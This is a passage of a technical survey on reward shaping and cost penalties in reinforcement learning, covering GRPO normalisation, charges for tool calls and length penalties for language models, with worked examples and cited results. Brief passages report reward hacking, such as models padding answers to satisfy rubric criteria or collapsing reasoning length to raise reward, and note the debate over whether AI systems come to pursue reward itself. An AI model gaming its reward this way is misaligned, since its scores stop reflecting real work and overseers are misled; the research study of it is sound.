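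A usage charge has no comparable guarantee. The amount it subtracts depends on what the learner did, so it can change both the ranking of policies and the slopes. A charge in potential-based form would have to be refunded at the end of each attempt, so it would not discourage use. Ng and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any extra reward not in that form can lead to a worse policy in some problem. This result doesn't count against charging for resources, because a cost penalty is meant to change the goal, whereas shaping is meant to guide the learner to the same goal.

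*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews later work that allows potentials to depend on the action or the time. It also describes a method for converting any extra reward into potential-based form, but researchers later found that this method could change the best policy.

### What shaping can still do

Shaping can still help a learner that works from samples and estimates, even though it doesn't change the exact objective. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner's updates as starting its estimates at different values, which influence what the learner tries first.

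*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends this result to teams of separate learners. Shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but can change which one the team reaches, because it changes how the learners explore. Earlier experiments had found that teams with a good potential reached better equilibria more often. A bad potential can waste exploration and slow learning, according to the Brown University lecture.

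Zou and colleagues show that if each state's potential equals the highest return available from it, the best choice earns an immediate reward of 0 and every worse choice earns a negative reward. The table applies this to a learner that decides whether to turn on A and then, if A is on, whether to turn on B, with a penalty of 0.3 per switch. The potential is 0.4 at the start, 0.7 after turning A on and 0 at the end.

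| Attempt | Original return | Shaped reward for choice about A | Shaped reward for choice about B | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on, then B on | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A on, B off | −0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| A off | 0 | −0.4 | no choice | −0.4 |

Shaping lowers every return by 0.4, so a learner that follows the exact gradient of the whole return behaves as before. But a learner that used only the immediate reward would now choose both switches. Computing this potential requires knowing the value of the pair of switches, which the learner had failed to discover.

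Shaping may have no effect on language-model training that compares whole rollouts. All attempts in a group start from the same question, so shaping shifts each total by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. Shaping can only have an effect if the method scores individual steps. *PGPO* (2026) does this by estimating potentials from groups of attempts that share a state, then assigning credit using the difference in potential between one state and the next. If the potentials matched the current policy's expected returns, credit would be more precise but the average slope would be the same, so the factored learner would stay trapped.

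The guarantee also depends on the other techniques used in training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when it holds under common techniques such as reward normalization and the reuse of stored experience. The paper treats the effect of fast-changing rewards on a learner's stability as unresolved. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robotics projects did without the guarantee and used simpler bonuses that can change the best policy.

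### Predicting training from the optimum or from the updates

AI safety researchers disagree more broadly about how to predict the result of training. Some ask which policy would earn the most reward. Others object that a reward changes the learner's parameters after the learner has acted, rather than serving as its goal, so they prefer to predict the result from the sequence of updates.

A learner's behavior influences the data it learns from, so it may never encounter a large reward, and a reward it never encounters causes no update. Different internal aims can also produce the same rewarded behavior during training, so knowing which policy scores best may not be enough to predict what the learner will do in a new situation.

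Those who predict a learner's behavior from the optimal policy argue that training methods do select for higher-scoring policies. They consider a higher score a strong initial reason to expect one policy over another, even though training could settle on a local optimum. They want critics to identify specific ways training would fail, not just warn that it could. They also argue that if a learner could plan far enough ahead to foresee how a large reward would change it, it could also foresee the reward and would pursue it. Critics respond that such a learner still plans with its own learned estimates of value, which may differ from the reward.

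The two-switch problem is an example of such a failure. With a penalty of 0.3, a factored learner that starts at p = q = 0.2 turns both switches off, which can be predicted from its updates but not from the optimum. This happens even with exact slopes, so missing experience isn't the cause. Predictions from the optimum are still correct for 82% of the factored learner's starting pairs, if all pairs are equally likely, and for every start when a joint policy is trained by projected gradient ascent. How reliable such a prediction is therefore depends on whether the policy chooses the switches separately or jointly, and on where it starts.

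Much of the wider dispute is about whether advanced AI systems will come to pursue reward for its own sake. The switches are not evidence either way, because a learner with two adjustable probabilities has no internal aims to compare.

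## Language models charged for tool calls

Many researchers train tool-using language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the source of the group-normalised advantages mentioned earlier. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate how well the agent usually does. It can also give a very small charge per call a large effect.

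### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Training repeats five steps.

1. Sample a group of attempts at the same question from the current policy, often 8 or 16.
2. Give each attempt a reward, minus any charges.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Give that advantage to every token the model wrote in the attempt, including those that form its tool calls. Text that a tool returned gets no advantage, because the model didn't write it.
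5. Update the parameters with these advantages, as in other policy gradient methods.

To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, training maximizes the following quantity for a token with advantage A:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. Many versions also penalize the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model.

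Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps advantages on a similar scale whatever the range of rewards. But if the rewards differ only because of the charge for tool calls, as when four attempts all fail after 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls, the division also cancels the size of the charge.

| Calls | Reward at 0.01 per call | Reward at 1 per call | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
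| 1 | −0.01 | −1 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −2 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.03 | −3 | −1.34 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the mean reward is −0.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.011. With a penalty of 1 per call, both are a hundred times larger, so the advantages are the same. If an agent is dropping its tools, lowering the penalty therefore won't change what it learns from this group.

The charge matters much less when one attempt succeeds. Suppose the Lisbon agent makes four attempts and is charged 0.01 per call. One attempt uses both tools and gets the right answer, one only searches, one only runs code, and one answers wrongly from memory. The success has an advantage of +1.73, each attempt with one call has −0.59, and the wrong answer from memory has −0.56. The gap between calling one tool and calling none is about 0.02. If a second wrong answer from memory replaced the success, the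 gap would be 2, about 85 times as large.

Groups without a correct answer are common early in training. If an agent answers correctly in 4% of attempts, about 72% of groups of eight attempts (0.96⁸) contain no correct answer. In those groups, the agent can learn only from the penalty for tool calls.

The two switches also succeed 4% of the time at p = q = 0.2. With a charge of 0.01 per switch, plain policy gradients give A a slope of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the learner adopts the pair. For GRPO, we sum the advantages of the attempts with A on and average over all possible groups of eight. Groups with a success contribute about +0.64 to this average and groups without one contribute −1.24, so the learner turns both switches on less and less, although the pair would earn 0.98. If p and q start equal, the learner keeps the pair only if they start above about 0.27. Without GRPO's division by the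 group's standard deviation, the threshold would be 0.01.

Some versions of GRPO avoid this. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called DAPO, which leaves out groups whose answers are all wrong or all right. Leaving out the all-wrong groups protects tools that the agent hasn't yet learned to combine. But DAPO also leaves out the all-right groups, which would be the safest place to learn which calls are unnecessary.

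### Why designers charge for calls

Without a penalty for tool calls, agents tend to make too many. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using a reward that depended only on the final answer. During training, the agent's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per question on the competition problems used for validation. The researchers also had the model attempt each question 1,024 times before reinforcement learning, and used those attempts to estimate the most calls a correct answer could reasonably need. The trained agents consistently exceeded that estimate.

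Models also overuse tools on easy questions. On grade-school word problems that the models usually solved without tools, four models with this kind of training averaged 1.42 tool calls per question, compared with 0.86 for six general-purpose open models. Access to tools lowered average accuracy on these problems by 3.3 points in the first group and 14.5 in the second. Part of that drop is probably an artefact, because the researchers appear to have picked the easy questions using the same tool-free attempts they used to measure tool-free accuracy. Lucky answers would therefore inflate that accuracy.

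Zeng and colleagues explain overuse with a simple condition. A tool is worth calling if

P(right with the tool) − P(right from memory) > λ × extra cost / reward

When λ is zero, a tool call raises the expected reward even if it adds only one right answer in 10,000, which explains why a model would learn to make calls that help slightly. A call that doesn't help at all leaves the expected reward unchanged, but GRPO may still reinforce it by chance, because every token in a successful attempt gets the same positive advantage.

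To test the explanation, they continued training with a charge of 0.05 per call, applied only to correct answers. A correct answer earned 1 before the charge, and a wrong one earned −1. The charge stopped growing at 16 calls, so a correct answer always scored at least 0.2. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

| Questions | Accuracy without charge | Calls | Accuracy with charge | Calls |
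|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

Nearly all the calls on the grade-school problems were unnecessary. The 4.2-point drop on AIME 2024 could mean that the penalty removed some useful calls, but that set has only 30 questions, so the drop is little more than one question. A larger model also made about 60% fewer calls, with slightly higher average accuracy.

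This is good evidence that a charge can reduce waste while doing little harm. But the agents had already learned to use the interpreter before the charge began, and it never applied to failed attempts. Both conditions protect useful options, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every call were charged from the start of training.

### Do early charges make agents avoid tools?

Chen and colleagues warn about strong early penalties while discussing OTC, a 2025 method whose reward combines correctness with sparing tool use. They acknowledge that OTC reduces unnecessary calls while keeping performance competitive.

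Chen and colleagues argue for the warning but don't test it. They don't compare their method, EAPO, with OTC or report a run with a flat penalty per call. They vary only the strength of EAPO's penalty, which the method already weakens on questions that the agent mostly gets wrong. Different strengths gave similar performance during roughly the first 25 training steps, which they attribute to that weakening. Their results therefore support starting with a weak penalty but don't establish what a strong one would do early in training. Ye and colleagues' comparison run, mentioned at the beginning, ended up making no calls and is more direct evidence of avoidance.

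EAPO multiplies each reward by

d + (1 − d)·exp(−β × extra calls)

where d is the share of wrong attempts in the group and β sets the strength of the penalty. Extra calls are those beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. Take β = 1 and a correct attempt with two extra calls. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, the multiplier is 0.35, so the attempt loses most of its reward. If only 2 of 16 are right, it is 0.89.

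This rule suits complementary tools. If the Lisbon agent succeeds only when it uses both tools, the fewest calls in a correct attempt is two, so using both incurs no penalty. On mathematics questions, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0 however many calls it used, so a group of such failures does not discourage tool use. One correct guess from memory would make both calls count as extra, but their penalty would stay small while most attempts failed. Oddly, extra calls can also reduce the penalty for bad formatting, because a badly formatted attempt earns −1 and a multiplier below 1 shrinks that loss.

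EAPO tests which questions need tools by disabling the tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts. With ordinary sampling, agents seldom try to answer without tools, so training produces little evidence about whether they could.

Chen and colleagues tested EAPO on nine sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. With a 7B model, it scored 7.3% higher than GRPO on average, in relative terms, and made 18% fewer tool calls. The reduction came from the knowledge questions, where the average fell from 2.87 to 2.08 calls per question, while mathematics stayed at about one. A well-designed penalty can also improve answers. When the researchers removed EAPO's penalty, calls on one set of knowledge questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2.

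Telling a trained model that tool calls are expensive reduces them less selectively. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of easy, medium and hard tasks, where the hard ones are nearly impossible without a tool. It compares a neutral prompt with one that describes tools as expensive and asks the model to use them sparingly. At the measured rates, making one fewer call per task on average would lower Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy on hard tasks and improved slightly on the others. These results come from prompting, so they don't measure what a model would learn from a penalty during training, but they show that a general instruction to economize can remove the calls a model needs most.

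### Negative credit without any charge

Training can discourage tool calls even when the reward does not penalize them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a common version of GRPO for multi-turn agents, where each turn ends with either a tool call or an answer. This version calculates the mean and standard deviation of rewards over turns, so an attempt with six turns counts six times.

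Suppose three attempts at a question are right and one is wrong. Each right attempt makes one call and then answers, which takes two turns, while the wrong one makes five calls and then answers, which takes six. The three right attempts together therefore take six turns, as does the wrong one, and their advantages are +1 and −1. If every call takes 40 tokens, the right attempts contain 120 tool-call tokens with an advantage of +1, and the wrong one contains 200 with an advantage of −1. The advantages of the tool-call tokens sum to −80, even though three-quarters of the attempts succeeded and the reward does not penalize calls.

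The paper proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the total credit for tool calls in a group is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones. In the example, wrong attempts contain 33 per turn, compared with 20 for right ones.

Wrong attempts often contain more calls because agents retry after errors. In one evaluation, an agent made another call on the next turn 89% of the time when its first piece of code failed to run, compared with 12% when the code ran. A high number of calls is therefore partly a result of errors, but training gives every call in a failed attempt the same negative advantage, including a retry that worked.

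Long attempts also have more influence on the update, because this version of GRPO averages over all tokens in the batch. Suppose each right attempt in the example has 200 tokens in total and the wrong one has 1,000, so that tool calls make up a fifth of every attempt. If each attempt had equal weight, the average tool credit would be (3 × 0.2 − 0.2)/4 = +0.1. Averaging over tokens gives −80/1,600 = −0.05.

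The researchers made the same comparison on 500 batches from one training run. In 368 of them (73.6%), tool credit was positive with equal weights and negative with weights based on length. In five batches, the signs were reversed. Both calculations used the same attempts, so these differences come from the weights, not from changes during training.

In that run, a 3B model's accuracy on validation questions rose to 39.0% by step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. The agent kept using Python, in 68% of attempts before the peak and 72% afterwards, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%.

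Negative total credit therefore does not necessarily push the agent away from tools. If every action available to the agent at some point in an attempt has the same negative advantage, the effects cancel on average, as they do with any baseline. With few samples, however, the update lowers the probability of whatever the agent happened to try, which could include well-formed code. The timing also leaves some doubt about the cause. Wrong attempts already had more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still improving. The gap was about five times larger afterwards, however.

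In a clearer case of avoidance from the same paper, a 1.5B model trained with ReTool, also without a penalty for tool calls, used its tool in only 1.5% of 25,600 attempts. Better policies with tools were possible, since a model trained with the paper's own method kept using Python and scored 59.1% on a standard mathematics test, against 51.9% for ReTool. The image-reasoning agents described earlier also stopped using their tools even though their training included no penalty.

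### A correction in three parts

The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), keeps the reward for the final answer but changes how training credits tool calls.

*Advantage projection* removes negative total credit. It calculates the average advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group and, if this is negative, adds the same amount to each token to bring the average to zero. In the example, the average is −80/320 = −0.25. The correction raises the advantage of calls in right attempts to +1.25 and of calls in the wrong attempt to −0.75, so the gap between them is unchanged.

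*Decision contrast* compares attempts that used a tool with attempts at the same question that didn't. The correction is

U = n/(n + η) × (mean reward with tools − mean reward without)

where n is the number of attempts in the smaller set and η reduces the correction when that number is low. If half of four attempts with tools are right, all four without are wrong, and η is 4, then U = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Training adds a multiple of U to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer.

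*Supervised replay* stores tool calls from correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in the same context. A discarded tool is hard to recover because the model no longer generates data on its use, but the stored calls remain available for training. The model must first succeed with the tool at least once.

| Model | Usual multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6% | 33.2% |
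| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6% | 15.2% |

The percentages are averages over six sets of mathematics questions. Removing any one of the three parts lowered the 1.5B model's score by 2.7 to 3.0 points. TACA also raised the success rate in a simulated online shop from 56.8% to 67.2%. The gains are consistent across models, but the researchers trained with only one random seed and left the variation between seeds to future work. None of the tasks charged for calls, so TACA's value under a cost penalty is still untested.

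### Comparing the remedies

When a charge does cause the problem, designers can normalise the accuracy reward and the charge separately within each group, then add the two advantages with a chosen weight on the charge. This also responds to Yan and colleagues' objection that adding the reward and the charge makes different kinds of attempts tie. The table gives the total advantage of the attempts with A on, again averaged over groups of eight at p = q = 0.2 and a charge of 0.01.

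| How the charge enters training | Average total for A |
|---|---|
| Added to the reward, then normalised together | −0.6 |
| Normalised separately, cost weight 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Normalised separately, cost weight 0.1 | +0.4 |
| On successful attempts only | +0.6 |

Separate normalisation works here if the weight is below about 0.3. Failed groups still discourage tool calls, but the designer controls how much. The disadvantage is that the weight no longer sets a fixed penalty per call. A group whose attempts differ by one call can produce the same cost advantages as a group whose attempts differ by ten.

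A simpler option, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, is not to divide by the standard deviation, so that a small charge stays small. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* tests Dr. GRPO without charges and reports an average accuracy of 29.0%, compared with 28.6% for the usual method. That result doesn't show how much Dr. GRPO would help with charges, where the arithmetic predicts a benefit.

Comparing attempts with and without tools, as EAPO and TACA do, shows whether a question needs tools, but the result depends on how well the agent currently uses them. For the switches at p = q = 0.2, only one in nine attempts that use any switch has both on. If rewards included a charge per switch, decision contrast would on average favor the switches only when the charge was below 0.1, although the pair is worth using at any charge below 0.5. The comparison also treats all tools as one choice, so it can't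 show which tools the agent should keep.

Designers could instead add a reward for calls on questions shown to need a tool. Sun and colleagues label a task as needing a tool if the model fails it without tools. They found that a simple classifier can predict this label from the model's internal activations before the model starts to answer. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers used these predictions to steer trained models, which reduced calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. Designers could in principle also use them to set rewards.

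A bonus equal to the charge would cancel it on questions that need tools, so a search without code would no longer lower the Lisbon agent's reward. But a question that the agent can't answer even with tools would also be labeled as needing them, so the bonus would cancel the charge for useless calls too. If the bonus were larger than the charge, the agent could increase its reward by making calls that achieve nothing.

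### Tests with tools that need each other

These studies provide little direct evidence about complementary tools. Zeng and colleagues gave their agents only a Python interpreter, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* relied mainly on Python. Its shopping task requires searching, navigating and buying in sequence, and the early steps lead to reward only if the later ones follow. However, the actions in that task carried no penalty.

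Chen and colleagues gave their agents both a search engine and Python, as in the Lisbon case, but they tested mathematics and knowledge separately and didn't select questions that need both tools. Their knowledge questions are closer to the Lisbon case, because many require several facts, and one search may be worthless without the next. On MuSiQue, a set of questions whose later steps depend on earlier ones, EAPO reduced the 7B agent's calls from 3.10 to 2.46 while the agent's score rose from 32.1 to 33.1. An agent can therefore keep useful chains of searches under a penalty that spares difficult questions. There was no run that penalized every call equally, so the result doesn't show whether a flat penalty would have made the agent abandon those chains.

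In three environments of Sun and colleagues' benchmark, the agent has to make three calls in a row, each using the previous call's result. This structure is close to that of the switch problem, but they use the benchmark to study prompts and steering, without reinforcement learning. None of the four studies compares the effect of the same charge on questions that need one tool and questions that need two.

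## Language models charged for the length of their answers

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Each token takes time and money, as a tool call does, and some of them are unnecessary. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model used 265 tokens to add 83 and 91 and subtract the sum from 200. After training with a length penalty, which is a cost penalty on tokens, it answered correctly in 54 tokens.

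Rewarding a model only for right answers does little to prevent long ones. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way with GRPO wrote 44% more than one fine-tuned on worked solutions, although it was also more accurate.

### Steps that may need each other

A model working on a problem can check a result, try a second method or return to an earlier line of reasoning. These are options in the same sense as tools, and some may be complementary. A check uses tokens immediately, but it raises the score only if the model finds an error, fixes it and finishes the solution.

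Suppose a check takes 100 tokens and finds an error in 30% of attempts. A repair takes another 200 tokens and leads to a right answer 80% of the time. If each token subtracts 0.0005 from the reward, the check costs 0.05 and the repair 0.1. If r is the probability that the model repairs an error it has found, the marginal value of checking is

0.3 × r × (0.8 − 0.1) − 0.05 = 0.21r − 0.05

This is positive only when r is above about 0.24. Below that, training makes the model check less often, even though a model that always repaired its errors would gain 0.16 per attempt by checking. The two-switch problem with sequential choices has the same structure. A model that has already learned to repair its errors starts with a high r, so training should not make it check less often.

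None of the studies in this section tests this interpretation. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) mention in *Think Dense, Not Long* that a strong penalty might make a model skip necessary verification on very hard problems, but they don't measure whether it does.

Some designers directly penalize a model for reconsidering its answer. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes both reflection and length, and adjusts both penalties to the complexity of the response. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that is lower when a correct answer contains many words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often introduce a check. This reduction doesn't apply to mathematics and reasoning tasks in thinking mode, where such words are a legitimate part of the output.

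There is better evidence that some parts of a solution matter more than others. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced stretches of a model's written working with single vectors. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, replacing random stretches cut the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 54.7% to 17.3%. Keeping the numbers and replacing only the text around them cut accuracy to just 51.8%. However, keeping the numbers also left about 80% of the original length, compared with 30% for random replacement, so length alone may explain part of the difference.

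### Four ways to charge for length

The simplest rule is a linear penalty that subtracts λ for every token, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to balance a reward for meeting a list of criteria for good reasoning. Longer answers meet more criteria, so a model could raise its score by padding them. With the penalty, the length of the reasoning stabilized instead of collapsing or growing without limit.

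A second rule compares each answer with others to the same question. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 model (2025) used such a rule, which Wang and colleagues give as

0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

Right answers receive this amount as a bonus or a deduction, while wrong answers receive it only when it is negative.

A third rule penalizes length only in right answers, which earn 1 − λ × length, and gives wrong answers 0. A fourth also scales the penalty by the question's difficulty, usually measured by the share s of attempts that are right. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on right answers by s raised to a chosen power, so the penalty is smaller on questions the model rarely solves. Its penalty starts only as an answer approaches the maximum length, and wrong answers receive a penalty that doesn't depend on difficulty.

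The table applies the rules to four attempts at one question, with λ = 0.0005. The last row multiplies the charge by s, which is 0.5 here.

| Rule | Right, 200 tokens | Right, 600 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Relative to the group | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Right answers only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers only, scaled by difficulty | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

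Under the first two rules, a long wrong answer scores lower than a short one, so if every attempt at a hard question fails, the model can learn only to give shorter wrong answers.

Another weakness of the relative rule is that the pressure to shorten answers doesn't ease as they become short. The rewards for the shortest and longest right answers in a group can differ by a full point however close their lengths are. Each extra token lowers the reward by 0.002 when the lengths span 500 tokens, but by 0.1 when they span only 10.

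### A penalty of 0.005 per token

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, with GRPO and a linear penalty of 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its answers on GSM8K, the grade-school problems mentioned earlier, shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. They conclude that a length penalty on written reasoning is not enough, because the model saves tokens mainly by giving up accuracy.

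Their figures also show the penalized score, which is accuracy minus 0.005 times the average length. On GSM8K it started at 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147. Each cell below gives the values at the start, step 30 and step 50.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9, 41.6, 35.6 | 78.4, 48.2, 29.4 | 0.147, 0.175, 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3, 12.2, 8.1 | 97.3, 59.7, 39.5 | −0.334, −0.177, −0.117 |
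| MultiArith | 97.8, 92.2, 83.9 | 41.3, 27.7, 17.7 | 0.772, 0.784, 0.751 |
| SVAMP | 64.3, 60.7, 54.3 | 40.1, 25.7, 16.6 | 0.443, 0.479, 0.460 |

On GSM8K, the loss of accuracy is evidence that the length penalty was too high, not that the model was stuck in a local optimum. The score rose throughout training, though that alone doesn't rule out a local optimum, as in the two-switch problem. Because the model began with its full reasoning, its starting score serves as the forcing test from the earlier section. Full reasoning scored 0.147, and the shortened answers scored 0.209.

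The model lost 18.3 points of accuracy and used 49 fewer tokens, which raises its score whenever the penalty is above about 0.0037 per token. At 0.005, the penalty for 200 tokens cancels the reward for a right answer. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model to answer without any working, and it got 21.2% of GSM8K right. That policy would score 0.21 before the small penalty for the answer itself, which is also more than full reasoning would score.

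The final policy was still not the best one available. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model, apparently also Llama-3.2-1B, on solutions written as terse equations. It got 52.8% of GSM8K right with only 25.2 tokens of reasoning, which would score about 0.40 under the same length penalty. The GRPO run ended while its score was still rising, so it's unclear whether the model would eventually have learned to write in terse equations too.

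These figures also come from test questions, whereas training maximized the score on the training questions and included a penalty for drifting from the original model. On MultiArith and SVAMP, two easier sets of word problems, the score fell slightly after step 30. That might be noise, or the model might have carried over habits that raised its score on harder questions. The experiment used only one size of length penalty, so it doesn't show what a smaller one would have done.

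### When answers collapse

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways length penalties fail. In length collapse, the answers become much shorter while the reward keeps rising. For example, a model trained with a penalty that follows a cosine curve answered an inequality with only the solution. In training collapse, the length and the reward both fall.

They compared several rewards on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives the average results.

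| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no length term | 39.3%, 745 tokens | 15.9%, 697 tokens |
| Cosine penalty | 33.7%, 463 tokens | 9.5%, 9 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5 rule | 35.9%, 424 tokens | 13.3%, 98 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues' reward | 42.5%, 597 tokens | 16.4%, 425 tokens |

Nine tokens leave room for little more than an answer. Wang and colleagues describe the collapse in length as reward hacking, but a rising reward could also mean that the penalty was too high or that the model was heading for a local optimum. To distinguish between these explanations, they would have had to score the longer answers with the penalty included.

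Training collapse is better evidence of failed learning. If the reward in the training curve includes the length penalty, the model scored higher before the collapse than after it. The collapse occurred with a penalty that already adapts to difficulty, so adapting the penalty doesn't guarantee stable training.

Their own reward uses a second model to rate how concise a solution is, and counts the rating only if the answer is right. When they added the rating to every answer instead, the average reward for correctness on validation questions fell by 9.8%. They also offer a proof that their reward makes the gradient less noisy. However, the weight that minimizes noise in the proof is negative and their experiments use a positive one, so the experimental results are the better reason to prefer the reward.

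*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tests more directly whether wrong answers should carry a length penalty. Right answers earned a bonus for brevity in every run, while the length penalty on wrong answers had a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every positive weight eventually led to collapse, which the paper defines as very short reasoning and a lasting drop in accuracy of at least 5% from the peak. One run that stayed stable, apparently without the penalty, was still 84.4% accurate at step 1,200 and used 59% fewer tokens.

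GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why a weight of 0.01 would be as dangerous as one of 0.10. In groups without a right answer, the division cancels out the size of the length penalty, as it did for tool calls.

A penalty weight of 0.01 should hardly change which policy has the highest score, provided the paper measures length on a scale of about 0 to 1. In that case, the collapse would be a failure of learning rather than a result of the penalty. This is the strongest sign of such a failure among these studies, but it comes from two random seeds, and the bonus for brevity may have raised the score of the collapsed policies. Scoring the stable policy with the 0.01 penalty would help determine whether learning failed.

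### Wrong answers in the baseline

Peng and colleagues identify a problem they call the dilution of the length baseline, which occurs even when only right answers are penalized for length. Wrong answers receive a length penalty of zero, and GRPO still includes these zeros in its baseline.

Suppose a right answer receives a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.0001 per token, and a wrong answer receives 0. A model makes eight attempts, and only two are right, with lengths of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and the group's mean is 0.2, so their advantages before division are 0.7 and 0.5. Without the length penalty, both advantages would be 0.75. If training compared the lengths of the right answers only with each other, and added the result to the advantage for being right, the totals would be 0.85 and 0.65.

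Dilution therefore removes 0.15 from both right answers, but they remain far ahead of the wrong ones, at −0.2. It also leaves the gap of 0.2 between the short and the long answer unchanged. In general, if n of G attempts are right and their average length is L, their average advantage is

(1 − n/G) × (1 − λL)

Dilution weakens the incentive to answer correctly, but the incentive stays positive as long as some attempts fail and the average right answer earns more than zero.

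Peng and colleagues' method compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the result by n/G, so the length penalty is smaller for hard questions. They tested each part of the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0%, 4,662 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| Full method | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
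| Lengths compared across all answers | 86.5%, 3,973 tokens | 25.4%, 11,111 tokens |
| Same charge at every difficulty | 86.3%, 3,044 tokens | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens |

The third row doesn't fit the theory well. Peng and colleagues derive that dilution penalizes correct answers too much, yet the version with dilution wrote longer answers than the full method. They attribute this to a weaker signal to shorten, which is a different problem from the one they derived.

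The last row supports Peng and colleagues' other argument, which they call the difficulty-penalty mismatch. A fixed penalty removed the whole gain on competition problems but did no harm on the easier set. A penalty scaled to difficulty recovered 4.6 points with only 7% more tokens. Those 4.6 points amount to little more than one of AIME's 30 questions, although Peng and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts at each.

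Fixed penalties can also reduce accuracy on easy questions. When Peng and colleagues trained another small model with GRPO and a linear length penalty on correct answers, its average length on GSM8K fell from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 3.6 points. Division by the standard deviation may again be responsible, because the answers to an easy question are often all correct, so their rewards differ only because of the length penalty.

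Ling and colleagues stopped using GRPO for this reason, after answer lengths fell very quickly in training. They instead use a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each answer with the mean of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Peng and colleagues also use this baseline, and *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* uses it because of the risk of instability.

### A charge that fades as answers get longer

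Ling and colleagues' powered length penalty gives wrong answers 0 and right answers

1 + α/√length

With α = 4, a right answer gets a reward of 1.23 at 300 tokens and 1.16 at 600. Between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens, the reward falls only from 1.05 to 1.04. The rule therefore puts little pressure on the model to shorten long solutions. It uses length as a sign of difficulty, so it doesn't need to estimate how hard a question is.

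They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on grade-school problems alone, with answers limited to 2,000 tokens.

| Test set | Before training | α = 4 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 90.1%, 218 tokens | 87.6%, 133 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.4%, 4,141 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 tokens | 78.9%, 816 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 54.7%, 12,816 tokens | 55.7%, 9,056 tokens | 42.3%, 7,242 tokens |

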